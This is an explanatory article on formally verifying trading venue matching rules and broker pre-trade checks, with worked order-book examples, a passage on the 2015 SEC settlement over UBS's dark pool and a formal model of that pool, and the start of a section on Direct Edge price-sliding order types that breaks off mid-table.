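# Formal verification of trading venue rules and financial risk checks

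## How venues match and check orders, and what formal verification adds

A trading venue is an exchange or other system that brings together orders to buy and sell securities and executes trades between them. At an electronic venue, a program called the matching engine ranks the orders and decides which of them trade, at what price and in what quantity. The venue's operator writes the rules that the engine should follow and files them with a regulator. Before sending a client's order to the venue, a broker runs automatic pre-trade checks on it, for example against a credit limit or a maximum size.

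Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a precisely described system behaves as intended on every possible input, or to find an input on which it does not. Its main users have been chip makers and aerospace engineers. Computer scientists have since applied it to venue rules and brokers' limits. Proponents of the "guaranteed safe AI" framework hope to get similar guarantees for AI systems from proofs about a model of the system and its surroundings.

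### One order, from the broker to a trade

Suppose a client wants to buy 500 shares of a company and will pay at most $10.02 per share. The client places a limit order, which is an order to trade at a stated price or better. The order may never trade, but if it does, the client pays no more than 500 × $10.02 = $5,010.

The broker's system checks the order first. In this example, the broker accepts no order above 1,000 shares and the client has $6,000 of unused credit, so the order passes both checks. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires brokers to have such controls under its market access rule. *Creating Safe and Fair Markets* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015), a white paper from the company that sells the verification software Imandra, gives such limits as examples of rules that translate easily into logic: no order above the trader's limit,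 no order above a system-wide size, and no short sale of a restricted stock.

The order then reaches the venue, which keeps an order book, the list of orders that have arrived but not yet fully traded. Here is a book with four lines.

| Order | Side | Arrived | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sell | 09:30:01 | $10.03 | 200 |
| B | Sell | 09:30:04 | $10.02 | 300 |
| C | Sell | 09:30:06 | $10.02 | 100 |
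| D | Buy | 09:30:02 | $10.00 | 400 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book will pay, here $10.00. The best offer (or best ask) is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $10.02. The spread is the two-cent gap between them, and nothing in the book can trade while that gap exists.

The client's order to buy 500 shares at $10.02 arrives at 09:30:07. Most venues rank orders by some version of price-time priority, in which better-priced orders trade first and, at equal prices, earlier orders trade first. B and C therefore come before A, although A arrived first, because they are priced a cent lower. B comes before C because it arrived two seconds earlier. The engine matches the client's order with 300 shares from B and 100 from C, then stops because A's price is above the client's limit. The client has bought 400 shares for $4,008. The remaining 100 shares go into the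 book as a buy order at $10.02, time-stamped 09:30:07, so the best bid is now $10.02 and the best offer is $10.03.

A market order has no limit price. According to the SEC's *Types of Orders*, it guarantees execution but not the price, and it generally trades at or near the current bid or offer. The SEC staff bulletin *Understanding Order Types* gives the example of an order for 1,000 shares of which half trade at $3.00 and half at a higher price. In the book above, a market order for 500 shares would take everything from B and C and then 100 shares from A at $10.03, for $5,011 in all. The broker's credit check is also harder, because the broker has no limit price to multiply by and must use an estimate. An estimate based on the best offer ($5,010) would have been only a dollar too low here, but the same method could be wrong by much more in a thin book or a falling market.

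### Pegged, hidden and other order types

An order type is a named set of instructions for pricing, ranking and executing an order. Limit and market orders are the simplest, and large venues offer many more.

The price of a pegged order follows a reference, commonly the national best bid and offer (NBBO), which is the highest bid and lowest offer displayed across US venues. If no other venue displays a better price, an order pegged to the NBBO midpoint is priced at $10.01 in the book above. After the client's limit order trades, the midpoint becomes $10.025 and the pegged order moves to that price. The operator needs a rule on whether the order also gets a new time stamp, since its owner did nothing to change the price.

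A hidden order is in the book, but the venue does not display it. Under plain price-time priority, a hidden offer of 200 shares at $10.02 that arrived at 09:30:03, a second before B, would trade ahead of B. An operator who wants to reward traders for showing their orders would put B and C ahead of it. Either rule works, but a trader who assumes the wrong one will misjudge the chance of a trade. For an iceberg order, the venue displays one portion and keeps the rest in reserve.

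Some order types can be expressed as simpler ones. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (Garg and Sarswat, 2022) models a venue with only three instructions (buy, sell and delete) and uses them to rewrite several common order types. A market order to buy becomes a limit order priced at the largest number the system can hold. An immediate-or-cancel order, which must never wait in the book, becomes an order followed immediately by a delete instruction. Iceberg orders do not fit this approach because their priority depends on factors other than price and time. Garg and Sarswat think the matching algorithm itself should handle them.

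A US venue also has to take account of prices on other exchanges. If another exchange displayed an offer at $10.01, a purchase from B at $10.02 would be a trade-through, an execution at a worse price than a protected quotation displayed elsewhere. Rule 611 of the SEC's Regulation NMS requires venues to have policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent trade-throughs, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) explains. On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, together with the prohibition on locked and crossed markets (a bid equal to or above an offer), and set August 17 as the deadline for comments, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Anyone who builds a mathematical model of a US stock venue has to decide whether to include Rule 611, and would have to revisit the model if the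 rule were rescinded.

### Where venues state their rules

How much an outsider can learn about a venue's rules depends on the venue's legal status. A US national securities exchange needs the SEC's approval before it opens, and its application and the approval are public. After that, it must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, and these filings are also public.

An alternative trading system (ATS) performs the same basic function under an exemption that lets it register as a broker-dealer and follow lighter requirements. Most ATSs for stocks are dark pools, venues that do not display their orders before they trade. In the first quarter of 2018, 33 ATSs reported trades in exchange-listed stocks and accounted for 11.4% of all shares traded, according to the SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018).

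Until that rule, an ATS described itself to the regulator on Form ATS, at least 20 days before it opened and again before any material change. The form covered how subscribers entered orders and how the system executed them. It was a notice that the SEC did not approve. It was also confidential, so a subscriber might have had no way to read the description of the venue it was sending orders to. The SEC worried that without information on order types and priority rules, market participants could not adequately understand how their orders would interact and match. It also worried about conflicts of interest, since the broker that runs an ATS often also trades in it. The SEC's 2015 order against the dark pool run by the bank UBS had already given an example of undisclosed rules.

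Form ATS-N replaced Form ATS for venues that trade listed stocks. The new requirements applied from January 7, 2019, and existing venues had until February 8 to file (Owens, Newman and colleagues, 2018, *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Regulation ATS*). Form ATS-N filings are public, and the SEC can declare one ineffective after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Item 7 of Part III of the SEC's *Form ATS-N* requires the operator to explain the priority of each order type on entry and any later change to it, when an order can receive a new time stamp, and when it could lose its place to a later order at the same price. For pegged orders, the operator must explain how price and rank respond to the NBBO. It must also disclose whether the terms differ between subscribers and the operator itself. A programmer would need to answer nearly the same questions before writing a matching engine.

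The operator writes the answers in prose, though, and the form's cover carries a notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the merits or accuracy of the disclosures. Intentional misstatements may be a crime, but an operator can also be mistaken about what its own software does.

### Testing and proof

Garg and Sarswat give two reasons why exchanges break their own rules. First, the rules are written in ordinary language, so they tend to be vague, and nobody has shown that they are consistent with one another. Second, operators traditionally rely on testing, running the software on large sets of data and fixing the bugs that appear. Testing removes many bugs, but one that needs a rare combination of events can remain for years. Traders may not notice it either, because each sees only a small part of the market.

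A test runs the program on chosen inputs, and no number of tests can cover every possible order book. A proof starts from a formal model, which describes the system in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The proof shows that the model satisfies a property, a precise statement that should hold for every input.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many order books, usually by induction. In a small example, the model is a matching engine that follows the procedure described earlier, and the property to prove is that the best bid is below the best offer after every instruction. An empty book satisfies this trivially. The next step is to assume that the property holds for some book and check that it still holds after any next instruction.

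- If it deletes an order, every remaining bid was already below every remaining offer, so the property still holds.
- If it adds an order to buy, the engine trades that order against the cheapest seller, then the next cheapest, until nothing of the order is left or the cheapest remaining seller asks more than its limit. If nothing is left, the book contains only older orders, which did not overlap before. If something is left, its price is below every remaining offer.
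- If it adds an order to sell, the same argument applies with the sides reversed.

So the property holds after any number of instructions. Garg and Sarswat carry out a full version of this argument in the proof assistant Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

When a property is false, trying to prove it can produce a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. Take the four-line book again, before the client's order arrives, and suppose a programmer writes a model in which an order keeps its original time stamp whenever its owner amends it. The property to prove is that shares added to an order never trade ahead of an order already waiting at the same price.

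At 09:30:08, the owner of B raises it from 300 shares to 800. At 09:30:09, someone sends an order to buy 500 shares at $10.02. In the model, B keeps its 09:30:04 timestamp, so it sells all 500 shares and C sells none. But 200 of those 500 shares entered the book two seconds after C did. The counterexample consists of the book, the amendment and the new order.

A tester could easily miss this failure because it requires an increase, a rival order at the same price and a large enough buyer, in that sequence. Reducing an order causes no trouble, and neither does increasing it if the next buyer wants 300 shares or fewer. The exchange whose data Garg and Sarswat used avoids the problem by letting an order keep its time stamp if its quantity falls and giving it a new one if its quantity rises or its price changes. Under that rule, C sells its 100 shares first and B sells the other 400.

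Real counterexamples can be much longer, so it helps to have software look for them. According to Ignatovich and Passmore, Imandra can turn a counterexample into a sequence of messages in FIX, a standard format for electronic orders, that reproduces the unfair behaviour in a dark pool. They also report a case study of a simple exchange in which checking one fairness condition required analysing more than 400,000 separate regions of the model's behaviour. The figure comes from a vendor with a product to sell, and dividing up the model differently would give a different number, but 400,000 cases are too many to write tests for by hand.

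### Where a verified system can still fail

A proof establishes that a model has a particular property, but people who trade on a venue care whether the running system follows rules that are fair to them. Even with a proof, the system can fail to do so for three reasons: a model error, a property gap or a conformance failure.

A model error occurs when the modeller misreads the rules. This can easily happen in the amendment example, because a rule that earlier orders trade first does not specify which time counts after an amendment. Stop orders, which become market orders once the stock reaches a set price, are also open to misreading. The SEC bulletin warns investors that some venues and brokers treat the stop price as reached when a sale takes place at that price, while others do so when a quotation reaches it. A modeller who picks the wrong reading can still prove theorems, but they will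 be about rules the venue does not follow. Working from the program instead of the rulebook removes this risk, but the model may then reproduce behaviour that the operator never disclosed.

A property gap is an omission in the statement that the modeller proves. Ignatovich and Passmore illustrate verification with a function that sorts lists of numbers. They require its output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. Similarly, a matching engine that threw away every order would satisfy the property that the best bid is below the best offer. Garg and Sarswat exclude such an engine by adding a property they call conservation, which says that the engine may not lose, invent or alter orders.

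Other gaps can be harder to see. The fairness condition in the 400,000-region case study was that the engine does not use information about clients when it sets prices. An engine could meet that condition and still let the operator's own orders trade before everyone else's at the same price. Credit limits can have a similar gap. If the check looks at each order alone, a system can accept ten $5,000 orders from a client with $6,000 of credit and still satisfy the rule "No order exceeds the client's credit."

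Conformance means that the running system behaves as the formal model does, and a conformance failure is a departure from the model. The program in production is often separate software written for speed, so a proof about the design does not establish how that program behaves. In *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, Passmore (2024) asks venue operators, among other questions, whether the fast implementation conforms to the design and whether the documentation of the order types matches the implementation.

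A firm can narrow this gap in several ways, some stronger than others. To demonstrate compliance, Ignatovich and Passmore recommend that a firm prove properties of its specification, use the specification to generate an extensive set of tests, and run the production system on them. This procedure still relies on testing to check the production system, though the testing is much more systematic than what most firms do by hand. A firm could go further by proving that the production code is equivalent to the specification, or by compiling the model itself into the program it runs. Garg and Sarswat use Coq to do the latter and obtain a working matching program.

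Even then, the proof covers only what is in the model. Garg and Sarswat take the time stamps of orders as given and say that the stamps may be inaccurate or unfair. If the network equipment in front of the engine gave C an earlier stamp than B, even a verified engine would serve C first.

For this reason Passmore lists testing and audit as separate steps after modelling and verification. In an audit, the firm or its regulator compares the record of actual trading with what the verified design would have done. The comparison can reveal a departure from the design that no one thought to test for, but only after the orders have traded.

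## The UBS dark pool: the 2015 SEC order and a formal model of its rules

UBS Securities LLC, a US subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS, has run a dark pool called UBS ATS since 2008. In the second quarter of 2014, it was the largest alternative trading system (ATS) for stocks in the country by dollar volume, with trades worth more than $416 billion. On January 15, 2015, the SEC settled a case against the firm over how it ran the pool between 2008 and 2012. Later that year, the founders of a London start-up built a formal model of the pool from a description UBS had made public, and used it to look for further problems.

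The SEC drew on UBS's internal emails and order data, while the modellers had only the public description. Their work therefore suggests which problems a formal model of a filing can reveal and which it will miss.

### The penny rule

Rule 612 of Regulation NMS sets a minimum price increment, or tick size, for orders. If a stock trades at $1.00 or more, a broker or venue may not display, rank or accept an order priced in fractions of a cent. Below $1.00, the minimum increment is $0.0001.

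The rule protects the value of a place in the queue. Suppose a buyer has been bidding $50.00 for 500 shares since morning. Without a minimum increment, a newcomer could bid $50.0001 and trade first, paying five cents more for the whole order. Mondaq's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees And Round-Lot Definition* explains that traders have little reason to show their orders if others can step ahead of them so cheaply.

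Rule 612 restricts the prices of orders but allows some trades at fractions of a cent. If the best bid is $30.00 and the best offer is $30.03, two orders pegged to the midpoint may trade at $30.015. An order with an explicit limit price of $30.015 is illegal, even though it would trade at the same price. A formal statement of the rule must therefore refer to how each order got its price, because the property "no trade occurs at a fraction of a cent" would produce counterexamples that are lawful trades.

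In September 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent price increment for certain stocks, but in June 2026 it postponed compliance until the first business day of November 2027, according to TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule*. If the change takes effect, a model will need a price increment for each stock, which the listing exchanges will recalculate periodically.

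### Sub-penny orders by design

In its settlement order, the SEC (2015) found that UBS ATS accepted and ranked hundreds of millions of sub-penny orders between May 2008 and March 2011. UBS had stated in its Form ATS that the pool would accept only orders in penny increments and would screen for others. Some of the illegal orders came from faults in UBS's software, but many came from two order types that UBS had created.

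The first, PrimaryPegPlus (PPP), was available from June 2010 to March 2011. A subscriber entered a percentage, and the system priced a buy order at the national best bid plus that percentage of the spread. UBS's user manual gave an example with a bid of $50.00 and an offer of $50.02. At those prices, a PPP order to buy at 10% would be priced at $50.00 + 0.10 × $0.02 = $50.002, which Rule 612 forbids. A few combinations give a whole-cent price, such as 50% of a two-cent spread, but when the spread is one cent, every percentage between 0 and 100 gives an illegal price.

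The pool generally followed price-time priority, so a PPP order at $50.002 ranked ahead of every order at $50.00, however long those had been waiting. The PPP buyer gave the seller a slightly better price, worth $1 on 500 shares in the manual's example. At launch, subscribers could choose a percentage as low as 1%, which would have bought the same advantage for ten cents. UBS staff worried that this was too little and raised the minimum to 10% on August 3, 2010. One high-frequency trading firm stopped using PPP as a result.

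The second order type, which the SEC calls Whole Penny Offset, was available from 2008 to June 2010. A subscriber could price an order one cent above or below the best bid, the best offer or the midpoint. This mistake is subtler than PPP because an order pegged to the midpoint is legal and so is a one-cent increment, but combining them breaks the rule whenever the spread is an odd number of cents. With a bid of $30.00 and an offer of $30.03, the midpoint is $30.015, so the offset gives $30.005 or $30.025. With an offer of $30.02 or $30.04, the midpoint and the offset prices are all whole cents. Whole Penny Offset orders led to trades in about 1.5 million shares between January 2009 and June 2010.

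### Sub-penny orders by accident

Technical faults produced tens of millions more sub-penny orders. Most came from one coding error in UBS's smart order router, a program that decides which venue should receive an order. To trade at the midpoint in UBS ATS, the router should have sent an order pegged to the midpoint. Instead, it calculated the midpoint itself and sent an immediate-or-cancel limit order at that explicit price. The pool also failed to reject these orders. UBS discovered the router error in May 2010 and fixed it within a few weeks.

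The other fault was in PTSS, UBS's platform for algorithmic trading. It began as an accident but continued partly by choice. In March 2010, a compliance officer received an automated report that UBS had sent more than a thousand sub-penny orders from PTSS to other firms' venues in a single day. The officer asked for a control to stop them. Another employee proposed leaving PTSS alone because a replacement, Rainier, was due in two months, but Rainier was late. In July, another report showed over 17,000 such orders in one day, and in August the compliance officer demanded a firm date for shutting PTSS down. UBS ATS kept accepting sub-penny orders from PTSS until at least September.

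### Who knew about PrimaryPegPlus

UBS began offering PPP to selected firms more than three months before its launch. Nearly all of them were high-frequency traders or market makers, which continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell. UBS sent them a new version of its manual, the Rules of Engagement, with the codes they needed to enter a PPP order.

In May 2010, one employee suggested making sure all clients knew about the new order type. The manager responsible for the pool replied that he did not want to push it too hard with the full subscriber base until he saw the results with two high-frequency firms. In July, another employee copied the coding instructions into an email to a potential subscriber but deleted the part about PPP, partly because of an earlier business dispute between UBS and that firm. In March 2011, UBS sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet showing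 which of its recent trades had been with retail orders, information that other subscribers did not normally get.

UBS withdrew PPP on March 11, 2011, after SEC examiners raised concerns about it. By then, about eight of the roughly 35 firms that were subscribers at the launch, and at least one firm that joined later, had received no notice that PPP existed.

### The natural-only crossing restriction

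From March 2010, a rule that UBS called the natural-only crossing restriction allowed some orders in the pool to avoid trading with certain subscribers, whose order flow UBS labelled "non-natural." UBS first chose these subscribers by subjective criteria and later used a measure of how market prices moved in the second after a subscriber's trades. The list consisted largely or entirely of market makers and high-frequency firms. Only orders from clients who paid to use UBS's trading algorithms got this protection.

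For example, a high-frequency firm bids $50.01 and a pension fund bids $50.00. A UBS algorithm then sends an order to sell at $50.00 with the restriction switched on. Under price-time priority, the high-frequency firm should buy first, but with the restriction, the pension fund buys instead.

There is a reasonable case for such a feature. Large investors often want to avoid fast traders, and UBS employees wanted to shield clients' algorithmic orders from any harm such traders might do. The SEC objected mainly to the secrecy. In September 2010, one UBS employee proposed telling a high-frequency firm about its label, but a colleague refused because the disclosure "raises too many questions." In its Rules of Engagement, UBS promised subscribers that orders would have priority by price and then by receipt time, and told them that they could trade with its algorithmic orders. The SEC found the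 first statement false, and the second was untrue for non-natural subscribers whenever an algorithmic order used the restriction.

UBS added the restriction to its manual in November 2011 but did not send the revised manual to all subscribers until July 2012. According to the SEC's press release (2015), this was about 30 months after the launch. UBS's Form ATS did not mention the restriction before December 2011.

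### The settlement

UBS agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, then the SEC's largest against an ATS. It also returned $2,240,702.50 in gains and paid $235,686.14 in interest, for a total of just under $14.5 million. UBS neither admitted nor denied the findings and did not contest them at a hearing, so they are the SEC's account of events.

Beyond the order types, the SEC also found that UBS had given 103 employees, mainly in information technology, access to live orders that they had no need to see, and had failed to preserve some order records. In 2011, the pool's share of trading in as many as four stocks was large enough to trigger a fair-access rule that barred UBS from reserving the natural-only restriction for its own algorithms without objective grounds.

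UBS's Form ATS did not mention the natural-only restriction. The SEC also faulted UBS for "inconsistent and incomplete statements" in the form about sub-penny orders and for failing to report a modification of the PPP order type at least 20 days in advance. It did not accuse UBS of leaving PPP out of the form entirely. These differences matter when judging what a formal model of the form would have revealed.

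### A model built from the 2015 filing

The start-up was Aesthetic Integration, the company behind Imandra. Its founders were Denis Ignatovich, who had headed a trading desk at Deutsche Bank in London, and the mathematician Grant Passmore. They entered the UBS Future of Finance Challenge, a competition for new technology, with an analysis of UBS's dark pool. Basar (2015), in *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning*, reported in December that they had won, and Passmore (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, writes that 620 companies from 52 countries competed. The study was also a sales document, since UBS was a potential customer.

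In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) based their model on UBS's public Form ATS of June 1, 2015. The form dates from more than four years after UBS withdrew PPP and five months after the settlement, so the model describes a later version of the pool than the one the SEC investigated. They did not consult UBS and had no access to its code. They warned that the form was ambiguous and that their reading might differ from what UBS intended.

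Their model is about 800 lines long and written in the Imandra Modelling Language, which is based on the programming language OCaml. The model can run like an ordinary program, and Imandra can also translate it into logic and reason about it. They estimated that someone who already knew the venue could write such a model in two weeks or less.

The model has five order types. Market, limit and pegged orders are firm and can trade immediately. The other two types are conditional indications, which let a trader signal interest without committing to trade. When the pool finds a possible match for an indication, it invites the trader to send a firm order. For every type, the model calculates an effective price, which is the price at which the order can trade given the current NBBO. For example, the effective price of a buy order pegged to the midpoint with a limit price is the lower of the midpoint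 and the limit.

After building the model, Ignatovich and Passmore wrote four properties. They based the first two on the SEC case, the third on a problem that Imandra detected while they were still entering the rules, and the fourth on the company's standard checks.

### Sub-penny prices and undeclared restrictions

The first property is that the pool's book contains no order at a sub-penny price once the pool has processed all messages and made all possible trades, whatever state it started in. This property covers every combination of orders and every change the operator might make to the settings.

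As worded, the property is narrower than Rule 612, which also forbids a venue from accepting or ranking such an order. The illegal orders from UBS's router were immediate-or-cancel orders, which either trade or disappear and so are never in the book at the end of the process. A pool could accept all of them and still satisfy the property. Ignatovich and Passmore note that their property is only one way to state the requirement, and they leave the exact wording to regulators and the industry.

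The second property is that only the restrictions declared in the form can stop two orders with compatible prices from trading. Since nobody can list everything that might be missing from a form, the property compares two states of the venue that match in every declared factor but may differ in any other way. The best buy and sell orders must trade in both states or in neither. If they trade in only one, an undeclared factor has caused the difference.

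This test works well for the natural-only restriction. In the first state, a UBS algorithm offers shares at $50.00 and a retail broker bids $50.00. The second state is identical except that the bid comes from a high-frequency firm labeled non-natural. With the restriction on, the orders trade only in the first state. If the label is not one of the declared factors, the two states form a counterexample.

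The property checks whether a restriction is disclosed, not whether it is fair. By 2015, UBS had declared four source categories for orders, including one for orders it judged to have "low to neutral reversion" and another for orders that fit no other category. Such a category may have much the same effect as the old label. But because the form lists it, the two states in the test must match on it, so the test produces no counterexample.

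The case study explains how to state these two properties but does not report a completed proof of either. Its only reported results are the two counterexamples to the other properties.

### Three orders in a circle

A matching engine needs a rule for deciding which of any two orders ranks higher, so that it can sort its book. The rule must be transitive, meaning that if Order 1 ranks above Order 2 and Order 2 ranks above Order 3, then Order 1 must rank above Order 3. Plain price-time priority is transitive, but Ignatovich and Passmore found that the rules in UBS's form, as they understood them, were not.

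Their counterexample has three orders on the same side of the book.

| Order | Kind | Effective price | Time stamp | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm | 10.0 | 237 | Irrelevant |
| 2 | Conditional indication | 10.0 | 237 | Larger than Order 3 |
| 3 | Conditional indication | 10.0 | 236 | Smaller than Order 2 |

All three have the same effective price, so other rules must decide between them.

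1. Order 1 ranks above Order 2. They have the same price and time, and in that case the form puts firm orders ahead of conditional indications.
2. Order 2 ranks above Order 3. Both are conditional indications, which the form ranks by price, then quantity and only then time. Order 2 is larger, so its later arrival does not matter.
3. Order 3 ranks above Order 1. One is an indication and the other is firm, so quantity does not count, and Order 3 arrived earlier.

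Each order therefore ranks above one of the others and below the remaining one, and no sequence respects all three comparisons.

A program that sorts orders by comparing pairs will still produce some sequence, but the result can depend on the sequence in which it reads them. Suppose it adds orders to the bottom of a list one at a time, moving each up as long as it outranks the order directly above. If the program reads the orders as 1, 2, 3, it leaves them in that sequence, with Order 1 first. It also leaves 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 unchanged, so any of the three orders could come first, and a subscriber could not predict which one from the form.

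Imandra has since published part of the model as an online notebook, with a counterexample that has the same structure. The firm order is for 8,367 shares and the indications are for 8,366 and 8,365, with time stamps of 1797, 1797 and 1796 respectively. The software found it in 0.042 seconds. The logic did not require prices to be positive, so the software could produce an absurd market with a best bid of 2,439 and a best offer of minus 2,437.

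The notebook then adds realistic conditions, such as positive prices and a bid below the offer, and repeats the check. The new counterexample has a market order with time stamp 1 and two indications with time stamps 2 and 0, all with an effective price of 8,858. The market order outranks the first indication because it is older, the first indication outranks the second because it is larger, and the second outranks the market order because it is older. (Oddly, the second indication has no shares left, but the cycle would remain if the first had two shares and the second had one.) The case study attributed the problem to the rule for orders with the same price and time, but this cycle does not depend on that rule, since no two time stamps are equal. The cycle arises because the model ranks indications against each other by size but against firm orders by time.

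The notebook's code also appears to contain two modelling errors. According to the form, the earlier of two indications with the same price and quantity comes first, but the code never compares their times. In another function, an option that should let a firm order interact with indications appears to block some of those matches instead. Neither error affects the transitivity counterexamples, because the sizes in them differ and the ranking code does not use the function with the faulty option.

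It is also unclear whether UBS's engine had the ranking problem. The form could describe two separate procedures, one for matching firm orders and another for sending invitations to the owners of indications. An engine might keep two lists, sort each by its own rule, and compare only the orders at the top. With the three orders above, Order 2 heads the list of indications and loses the tie with Order 1, so the final sequence is 1, 2, 3. This sequence is stable, although Order 3 waits behind a firm order that arrived after it. The form does not specify such a procedure. The counterexample shows that applying the written priority rules to all orders together leads to a contradiction. Ignatovich and Passmore acknowledged that they knew nothing about the real implementation, but argued that a difference between it and the form would also be a major problem.

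### An option that overrides priority

The fourth property is meant to rule out queue-jumping. If two orders have the same arrival time, quantity and crossing restrictions, and the first has an effective price at least as good as the second's, the first should trade first. Imandra found a counterexample to this property as well.

The cause was a client setting called PegLimitConstraintMode, which applies to orders pegged to the midpoint. Suppose the national best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.04, so the midpoint is $10.02. A client pegs a buy order to the midpoint but adds a limit of $10.01. In most modes, the order may trade at its limit, but in mode 2 it will not trade while its limit is below the midpoint.

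Suppose a second client has entered an ordinary limit order to buy at $10.00, with the same quantity and arrival time as the first order, and someone offers shares at $10.00. The first order has the better effective price, $10.01, but it cannot trade in mode 2, so the second client buys the shares. Giving both orders the same setting does not change this outcome, because the setting has no effect on an ordinary limit order.

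The property was too strong and needs an exception for orders that the client's own settings bar from trading. The pool's behavior is hardly a defect, since UBS had described the option in its form and the client who lost the trade had chosen it. Imandra's current documentation, which still uses the UBS ranking example, treats revising a property as routine. A counterexample may be a reason to change the model, the property or both, and in the experience of Imandra's developers, people rarely state a complex property correctly the first time.

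### Would the model have prevented the fine?

Ignatovich and Passmore claim that UBS could use their technology to "prevent further regulatory fines" over the design and implementation of its dark pools. The SEC's findings provide a way to test this claim, at least in retrospect.

It holds up best for the two sub-penny order types. If the old Form ATS gave the pricing formula for PPP, a model of the form would have revealed a conflict with the promise to accept only penny prices. The authors believed that UBS had not disclosed the order types to regulators, in which case a model of the form would not have included them. The SEC's charges are consistent with either possibility. UBS could have found the problem with PPP without a theorem prover, since the example in its own manual had an illegal price. Whole Penny Offset is a better example of the method's value, because it fails only when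 the spread is odd, and software that searches for counterexamples would find such a case quickly.

A model of the pool would not have covered the router, which was a separate program, but it could have generated a conformance test that sent the pool an order at $30.015 and expected a rejection. UBS ATS would have failed that test. It would also have failed the same test written by hand, and apparently nobody at UBS ran one in time. PTSS supports the case study's claim even less, because automated reports had already identified the fault and UBS still took at least six months to stop it. As evidence of the need for better tools, the case study quotes an email in which a manager discouraged further research into PTSS, but the manager wrote that UBS already knew about the problem.

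The natural-only restriction is harder still because it was absent from the Form ATS before December 2011, so a model built from the form would have lacked it too. The second property would have held in that model. Someone could have correctly proved that the disclosed rules contained no undisclosed restriction, even though the real pool blocked trades every day.

Generated tests might not have exposed it either. Imandra generates tests by dividing the model's behaviour into regions and taking sample inputs from each. In a model without the restriction, no region depends on whether UBS considers a subscriber non-natural, so the tests would pair a UBS algorithm with a high-frequency firm only by chance. A tester would have to apply the idea behind the second property to the running system, by repeating the same match with different subscribers and checking whether the outcome changed.

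Verification would have been more powerful if it had checked UBS's actual program against the firm's statements to regulators. Imandra's developers report that in financial work they often turn an operator's statements to regulators into the properties to verify. For UBS, this would mean modelling the program and trying to prove that it accepts only penny-priced orders and ranks them by price and then time. PPP and the natural-only restriction would both produce counterexamples, whether or not the form mentioned them. But only UBS, or a regulator with access to its code, could build such a model. Even then, someone at the firm would have to act on the result, and several employees already knew about both features and chose not to tell all subscribers.

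An outsider's best chance of detecting an omitted rule is to audit trades. If a regulator replayed the pool's orders through a model of the disclosed rules, it would find orders from UBS's algorithms repeatedly passing over better-ranked orders from the same few firms. The replay requires complete records of orders as well as trades. In an earlier white paper, Aesthetic Integration warned that data on completed trades alone would rarely show whether a dark pool used a client's identity to set priority. For parts of 2010, UBS failed to keep the data that showed which orders used the restriction.

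The regulator also needs a usable version of the rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, had proposed to reconstruct the order books of ATSs from data on order events. In a letter to FINRA, UBS doubted that the reconstruction could adequately account for the bank's source categories and crossing restrictions. Aesthetic Integration, in a letter about the trading venue IEX, proposed that regulators ask operators to write their specifications in a mathematically precise language. An operator could still omit a feature, but a regulator could run the specification on real orders and look for trades that did not match it.

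## Exchanges whose systems departed from their filed rules

UBS's Form ATS was confidential, whereas national securities exchanges file their rules publicly. Four large US exchange operators still ran systems that violated their own rules or federal trading rules at times between 2008 and 2015. In one of the four cases, the filed rule itself was probably part of the problem, and code that followed it exactly could make illegal trades.

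### The duty to file

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an exchange to file every new rule and rule change with the SEC, and Section 19(g) requires it to obey the rules it has filed.

The SEC publishes each filing for comment, and significant changes usually take effect only after it approves them. A change that the exchange labels non-controversial takes effect on filing, but the exchange must normally wait 30 days before using it, and the SEC can suspend it within 60 days.

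Under the SEC's Rule 19b-4, the duty to file extends beyond the rulebook to any material aspect of how the exchange's facilities operate, unless an existing rule reasonably and fairly implies it. A priority rule that exists only in the matching engine's code therefore needs a filing. The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015) points out that a technical specification, which members' programmers use to learn how to send orders, does not count as a filing.

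Section 19(g) is close to a legal duty of conformance, with the filed rules in place of a formal model. Section 19(b) adds a duty of completeness, because the rules must cover everything material that the system does. Completeness is harder to test, because someone can confirm that the system matches every sentence of the rulebook and still miss a feature that the rulebook never mentions.

### Direct Edge: one rule, three order types

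EDGA and EDGX, two exchanges owned by Direct Edge, opened in July 2010. EDGX handled about 8 to 9% of US trading in listed stocks and EDGA 2 to 3%. The SEC's case against them was about price sliding, a procedure for orders that an exchange may not display at their own price.

Suppose the national best bid is $7.99 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. A trader sends EDGX an order to buy at $8.01 and forbids it to route the order elsewhere. Displaying the order at $8.01 would cross the other exchange's offer, and displaying it at $8.00 would lock that offer. Rule 610(d) of Regulation NMS requires exchanges to have rules against both, so EDGX displays the order at $7.99. EDGX also has to decide whether the order can trade at $8.00 while it is displayed at $7.99, and what place it gets in the queue if the other exchange's offer rises and EDGX may display the order at $8.00.

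The filed rules of both exchanges described a single procedure, but the systems offered three order types. One of these, Hide Not Slide, worked differently on the two exchanges.

| Procedure | Displayed at | Ranked at | When $8.00 becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed rule | $7.99 | $8.00 | Moves to $8.00 with a new time stamp |
| Single Re-Price | $7.99 | $7.99 | Stays at $7.99 |
| Price Adjust | $7.99 | $7.99 | Moves to $8.00 with a new time stamp |
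| Hide Not Slide on EDGA | $7.99 | $8.00 | Appears at $8.00, usually with its old time stamp |
| Hide Not Slide on EDGX | $7.99 | $7.995, with discretion to trade up to $8.00 | Appears at $8.00 with a new time stamp, but ahead of almost every other order at that price |

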